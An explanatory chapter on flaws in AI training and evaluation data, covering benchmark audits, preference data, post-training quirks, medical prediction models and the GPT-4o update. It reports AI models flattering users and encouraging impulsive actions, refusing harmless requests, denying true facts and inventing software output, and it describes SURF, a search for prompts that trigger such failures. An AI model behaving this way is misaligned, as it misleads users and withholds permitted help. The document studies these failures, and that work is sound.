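In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the uncertain questions only needed expertise the reviewers lacked, so the questions that weren't accepted unchanged, nearly three quarters of the exam, were not necessarily all wrong. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions but also looked at answers from AI models, which may have moved some of the new answers towards those models tend to give.

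A cheaper method uses only the pattern of models' answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives the chance that a model matches the official answer as

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, c is the chance for a very weak model, and d is the chance for a very strong one.

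Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the formula becomes c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls as ability rises. If this version fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong. A language model combined the assessments of several strong models and classed the official answer as wrong for 95% of the 200 questions that the method ranked as most suspicious. Both the method and this check rely on strong models, so both go wrong if those models make the same mistake.

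Many of the errors came from older datasets. Wrong answers in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, reappeared in later benchmarks that reused it. Wrong answers can also help identify a model that has learned the benchmark itself. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong answers that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

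### Whose preferences train assistants

Preferences between two replies are harder to check than arithmetic, where an auditor can look up the right answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of such preferences. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors among 8,552 pairs. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 of those errors, and all three agreed on 38.

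The people who supply preferences are not always consistent either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting more answers from the same people would not average it out.

A very small group of people can shape a model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the identity of these workers as an open question. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families from five companies. The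 companies usually explained how annotators compare answers, but gave little information about how they choose and train annotators.

Recruiting more varied annotators is a partial remedy, because annotators can only choose among the answers they see. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of the PRISM dataset recruited people from 33 underrepresented countries.

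*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, a grieving user might prefer a secular answer or one that draws on their faith. When given the same prompts, the models produced English answers that nearly all favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

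When a model generated four answers to a prompt, as is common in collecting preferences, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so people who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one. Zhang and colleagues found that common training methods could not learn these preferences even from the PRISM dataset. When they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and training worked much better. One model with this instruction gave more useful choices than 21 models without it. These figures are approximate because an AI judge classified the models' values, and it was right 80–91% of the time on answers with known values.

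### The model that disputed a correct sum

In early 2026, when someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered "No", called the sum incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model could add, but something about the question made it contradict the user.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) think that such behaviour comes from the way developers assemble the data they use after pretraining. They combine separate batches, or chunks, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. Each batch tends to have its own format and phrasing. A model can learn to treat the format as a signal for the behaviour, just as an image classifier can learn to identify a bird by the background.

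Haiku 4.5's answer depended heavily on the exact wording of the question. It denied that 2+5 equals 7 in all 20 attempts at "Does 2+5 equal 7?" and in none of the 20 attempts at "Can 2+5=7?". The researchers tried dozens of versions and saw no clear pattern.

They built a program called SURF to search for such failures. It needs only a model's answers, so they could use it on commercial models. It works in rounds:

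1. The researchers describe a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. A language model writes several hundred prompts. Each combines up to five features from a long list, such as a scientific subject or a demand for a yes-or-no answer.
3. The model under test answers the prompts, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and uses their features more often in the next round.

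A search usually settled after 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel and examined the top 75 prompts. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its 75 prompts, GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 also refused harmless requests on every prompt from a separate search for refusals.

These percentages describe prompts that a program selected because they caused failures, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see a failure. The commercial models have since been replaced, Haiku 4.5 by Haiku 5.5. But when Murray and colleagues reworded the most effective prompts in 20 ways and ran each version 100 times, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of the answers. The failures were much rarer when Claude models had their usual system prompts.

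### Tracing failures to the training data

Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's training data, so Murray and colleagues turned to Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Anyone can inspect the roughly 940,000 examples that Ai2 used for supervised fine-tuning.

Their second program, TURF, starts from a bad answer and looks for the feature of the user's prompt that may have triggered it. Beforehand, a language model describes each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases, and the program groups the phrases about prompts by meaning into 25,000 groups. One AI judge then describes the bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it, and a second judge picks the phrases that best explain the fault. The program finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training responses and counts how often each group of prompt phrases occurs with them. The feature of the user's prompt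 with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. Of the 1,000 matches in the training data, 831 had prompts with elaborate, formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single batch of coding tasks. They also found several other patterns of this kind.

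| Pattern in the training data | What Tülu 3 did |
|---|---|
| One batch of mathematics problems often uses LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and its answers often call software that Tülu 3 cannot run | Invented the software's output more often when a question contained LaTeX |
| Data-extraction tasks have headings such as "Context:" and ask for "yes" or "no" | Gave very short answers to logic questions in the same layout, with 14% lower accuracy |
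| 220 examples teach the model that Ai2 made it | Sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models |
| A few examples refuse to give technical details of the iPhone 13 | Refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13 |

These matches are correlations, so Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data to test for causation. Tülu 3's training data includes a batch of about 11,000 examples that teach it to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of them reject false claims about inventions, such as the assumption in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims about inventions as well, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

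The rejections fit the rule "deny false claims about inventions" and the rule "deny any claim in this form" equally well. Murray and colleagues varied the number of training examples in which a false claim was rejected and the number in which a true claim was accepted. Fewer rejections and more acceptances each made models less likely to deny true facts, and the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. Leaving out the rest of the batch also reduced denials of true facts, so examples with a different format had contributed to the fault.

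A second test examined a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase occurs in more than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples. Models fine-tuned on data without the phrase never used it, and how often the others used it depended on the mix of fine-tuning data.

These tests are good evidence that the fine-tuning data caused both faults. The tests did not include the later stages of Tülu 3's training, which sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened such habits but generally did not remove them. They also do not explain Haiku's answer about 5+8. A batch of corrections like Tülu 3's could have caused it, but only Anthropic has the data to check.

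### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The text as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 10*) requires training, validation and test data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible, and must suit the people, places and conditions the system is meant for. Developers must check the data for biases and gaps. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these standards also apply to labels.

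Article 10 does not apply yet. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

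The article sets no maximum error rate and no measure of representativeness, so an auditor would have to choose both. The auditor could check for errors by asking experts to relabel a random sample. If they found 30 errors in 1,000 labels, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. But the overall rate can be low even when one group's rate is high. In the Waterbirds data, 1,000 random pictures would include only about 12 waterbirds on land, so the auditor should take a separate sample from each group.

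To check whether the data are representative, the auditor needs to know how people will use the system. Before release, the auditor compares the data with the developer's description of the intended use, and after release with records of actual use. Audits of commercial face-analysis and medical systems have measured error rates separately for different groups of people, which requires knowing who belongs to each group. The amended Act allows developers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

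Ambiguous data are the hardest to detect, because every example can be correct. An auditor would have to identify which combinations are missing, such as older students in the shop's receipts, and test the system on them.

### What documentation leaves out

Developers can make an auditor's work easier by documenting their datasets. A datasheet or data card typically records who collected the data, when and why, where the examples came from, who labelled them and the dataset's intended uses. These details can reveal some mismatches between the data and those uses before anyone trains a model, for instance that all the photographs come from one country.

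Records of who annotated a benchmark are often incomplete. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed 29 papers whose benchmarks relied on human annotators, and 17 gave no information about who the annotators were. None of the papers gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity.

Even a complete record contains only what the makers knew or thought to check. It could give the number of annotators and their instructions without revealing that they consistently mislabelled one kind of picture. Documentation also usually describes one dataset at a time, but some faults arise only when developers combine several. Formal vocabulary in a batch of coding tasks is harmless if the model only ever writes code. In Tülu 3, this vocabulary became a cue because the other batches rarely used it, and an accurate datasheet for the coding tasks would not have mentioned that.

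## Failures recorded after deployment

Some faults in training data become apparent only when a model is used with people or in places that its developers did not test. The model may handle unfamiliar cases poorly or, like the CoinRun agents, competently pursue the wrong goal. As with audits, the cause of a failure is often hard to prove.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study simulated screening rather than testing a product in use, but the X-rays came from ordinary care and nobody had added artificial cues to them.

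The training images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. To check whether the network would work in other hospitals, Zech and colleagues tested it on 3,807 images from Indiana, where the rate was 1.0%.

The measure of performance was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

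The model could have achieved much of the higher figure by recognising which hospital each image came from. Across the two hospitals, about 91% of images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing ranks half of those pairs correctly. That makes an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

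A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in pneumonia rates encourage this shortcut by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

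| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal rates of pneumonia between the training hospitals raised the networks' AUC at those hospitals by up to 0.16 but did not raise it in Indiana. It is less certain whether they made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

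The network trained on both hospitals was mainly making competent use of the wrong cue. Within a single hospital, where the shortcut doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as those of networks trained on one hospital alone. It could recognise pneumonia moderately well, but its high overall score also came from recognising hospitals. Pooling the data may still have been worthwhile, since networks trained on one hospital scored only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana.

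Training and using a model in one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. They recommended testing such systems at a wide variety of hospitals before relying on them.

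The labels may also have contributed to the difference between hospitals. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

### Faces missing from the test data

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label faces as male or female. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

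The usual test sets were poorly suited to detecting this. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, had lighter skin, as did 86.2% of those in Adience, another benchmark. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a service that misclassified a third of them would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of average accuracy.

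"Gender Shades" tested commercial face-analysis services on a more balanced set of images, the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries were chosen for their range of skin tones and high proportions of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and 21.3% of the people were darker-skinned women. The portraits had steady lighting and similar poses, so the services failed under fairly easy conditions. However, default camera settings suit lighter skin, so some darker faces may have been badly exposed.

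The most likely explanation is that the systems had not learned to handle faces that were rare in their training data. The composition of the public benchmarks is only indirect evidence for this, because the audit did not cover the vendors' own training data.

### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

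Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76–0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

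According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert threshold low, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The hospital's threshold was within the range Epic recommended.

The training labels are a better explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh thought Epic's own analysis used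 an unsuitable definition of sepsis, but he did not think the analysis was wrong.

Hospitals needed a warning before their staff suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model gave one in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They first counted all the model's scores, then only the earlier ones.

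| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Until clinicians first ordered relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The model predicted no better than chance before clinicians acted. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem in X-rays. Many images of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors inserted to treat it, so a network could learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients.

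The sepsis model combined both kinds of failure. It was quite good at identifying patients whom doctors were already treating, which is close to what its labels described. It was poor at early detection, but that is a hard task because less information about a patient is available at that stage. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they counted only scores from before clinicians acted.

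The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

### The second version of the alert

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, its labels follow a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The table gives the AUC, the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, and the share of patients above that score who had sepsis.

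| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC for the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. Better labels and more representative data may have helped, but Epic changed the type of model at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes.

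The share of sepsis cases caught at a given score threshold also varied between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. False alarms remained common everywhere. Staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

The researchers excluded from these results patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises against relying on the model during that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory.

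The alerts may also have changed what the study measured. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, a doubtful case could be counted as a correct prediction. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Studies can therefore disagree partly because they define sepsis differently, even when the model and the patients are the same.

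The mix of patients also affected the model's measured performance. Under the definition of sepsis used in training, its AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure also covers 135,163 emergency visits that did not lead to admission, only 0.3% of which involved sepsis. Telling these patients from seriously ill ones is easier than finding sepsis among the seriously ill.

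The new version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one did. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall from 0.89 when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In a similar check, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the AUC fell by only 0.01–0.03. The two studies treated the timing differently, which may explain why their results differ.

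The problem is now smaller but has not gone away. Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI tools for sepsis, reports that many models with impressive research results perform inconsistently in practice, because patients, medical routines and the quality of records differ between hospitals. None of these figures measures whether the alerts save lives, which also depends on how staff respond to them.

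Systems that detect pneumonia from X-rays have had similar trouble since Zech and colleagues' study. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) repeated an experiment on a public collection of children's X-rays, this time using images from another hospital. The networks' average scores fell by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the second hospital based its diagnoses partly on tests for the microbe responsible, so its categories may have been harder to tell apart in an image.

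### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them had begun to ask it for personal advice.

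The update added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings were consistently biased towards agreement. OpenAI thinks the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

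OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one. Most of these measures also reflect what users like, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery, and it released the model because the users' response was positive.

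Complaints and other early signals made the problem clear within two days. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, to let some users try new models earlier, and to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when quantitative test results are good.

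The model could still answer questions, and users in the trial liked it, but it had learned the wrong goal. The same examples could reward both helping the user and pleasing the user, and where the two conflicted, a thumbs-up could favour pleasing them.

It is unclear how much of the failure came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. In its two accounts, OpenAI didn't compare the model with a version trained without the ratings or report how often the model flattered people. It published both within about a week of the withdrawal, so they can't show whether later models do better.

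### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known failure of this kind probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies held-out photographs perfectly but fails on new ones. It has learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days.

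*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which contradict one another on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, the weather is sometimes reversed, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. No version can be traced to a report by anyone involved. The story was circulating by 1991, when a BBC documentary included it. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already calls it a "legend", as *Detecting Tanks* points out, but a book Hubert Dreyfus published that year tells it without using that word.

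In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their published paper mentions no failure, and their method included a step that removed overall differences in brightness.

The story may have started with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier and suggesting to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually came to present it as fact. This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the talk was about Kanal's project.

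Researchers deliberately trained a network badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. This example has also changed in the retelling, and people often describe the flaw as an accident.

The data in the tank story are ambiguous, but every photograph is genuine and every label is correct. A 1994 chemistry paper nevertheless used the story to illustrate "garbage in, garbage out".

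*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern networks usually start from pretraining on large and varied collections of images, and developers often vary the brightness of training images. Models also tend to lose some accuracy on new data but remain useful. If the problem were common and serious, the argument goes, people could cite plenty of real cases and would not need a fictional one.

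The X-ray networks partly support this, because even in Indiana they did much better than guessing. But Epic's first sepsis model was useless for warning doctors about patients they did not yet suspect, and hundreds of hospitals had installed it. A shortage of famous cases is also weak evidence that failures are rare. Vendors seldom publish their training data, and many hospitals adopt prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, so failures may go unnoticed.

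Selective reporting can also make failures seem more common than they are, since a dramatic failure attracts more attention than a model that works as expected. Even for one well-studied product, results vary widely between tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside evaluations of Epic's first model had reported AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as the best figure Epic had claimed.
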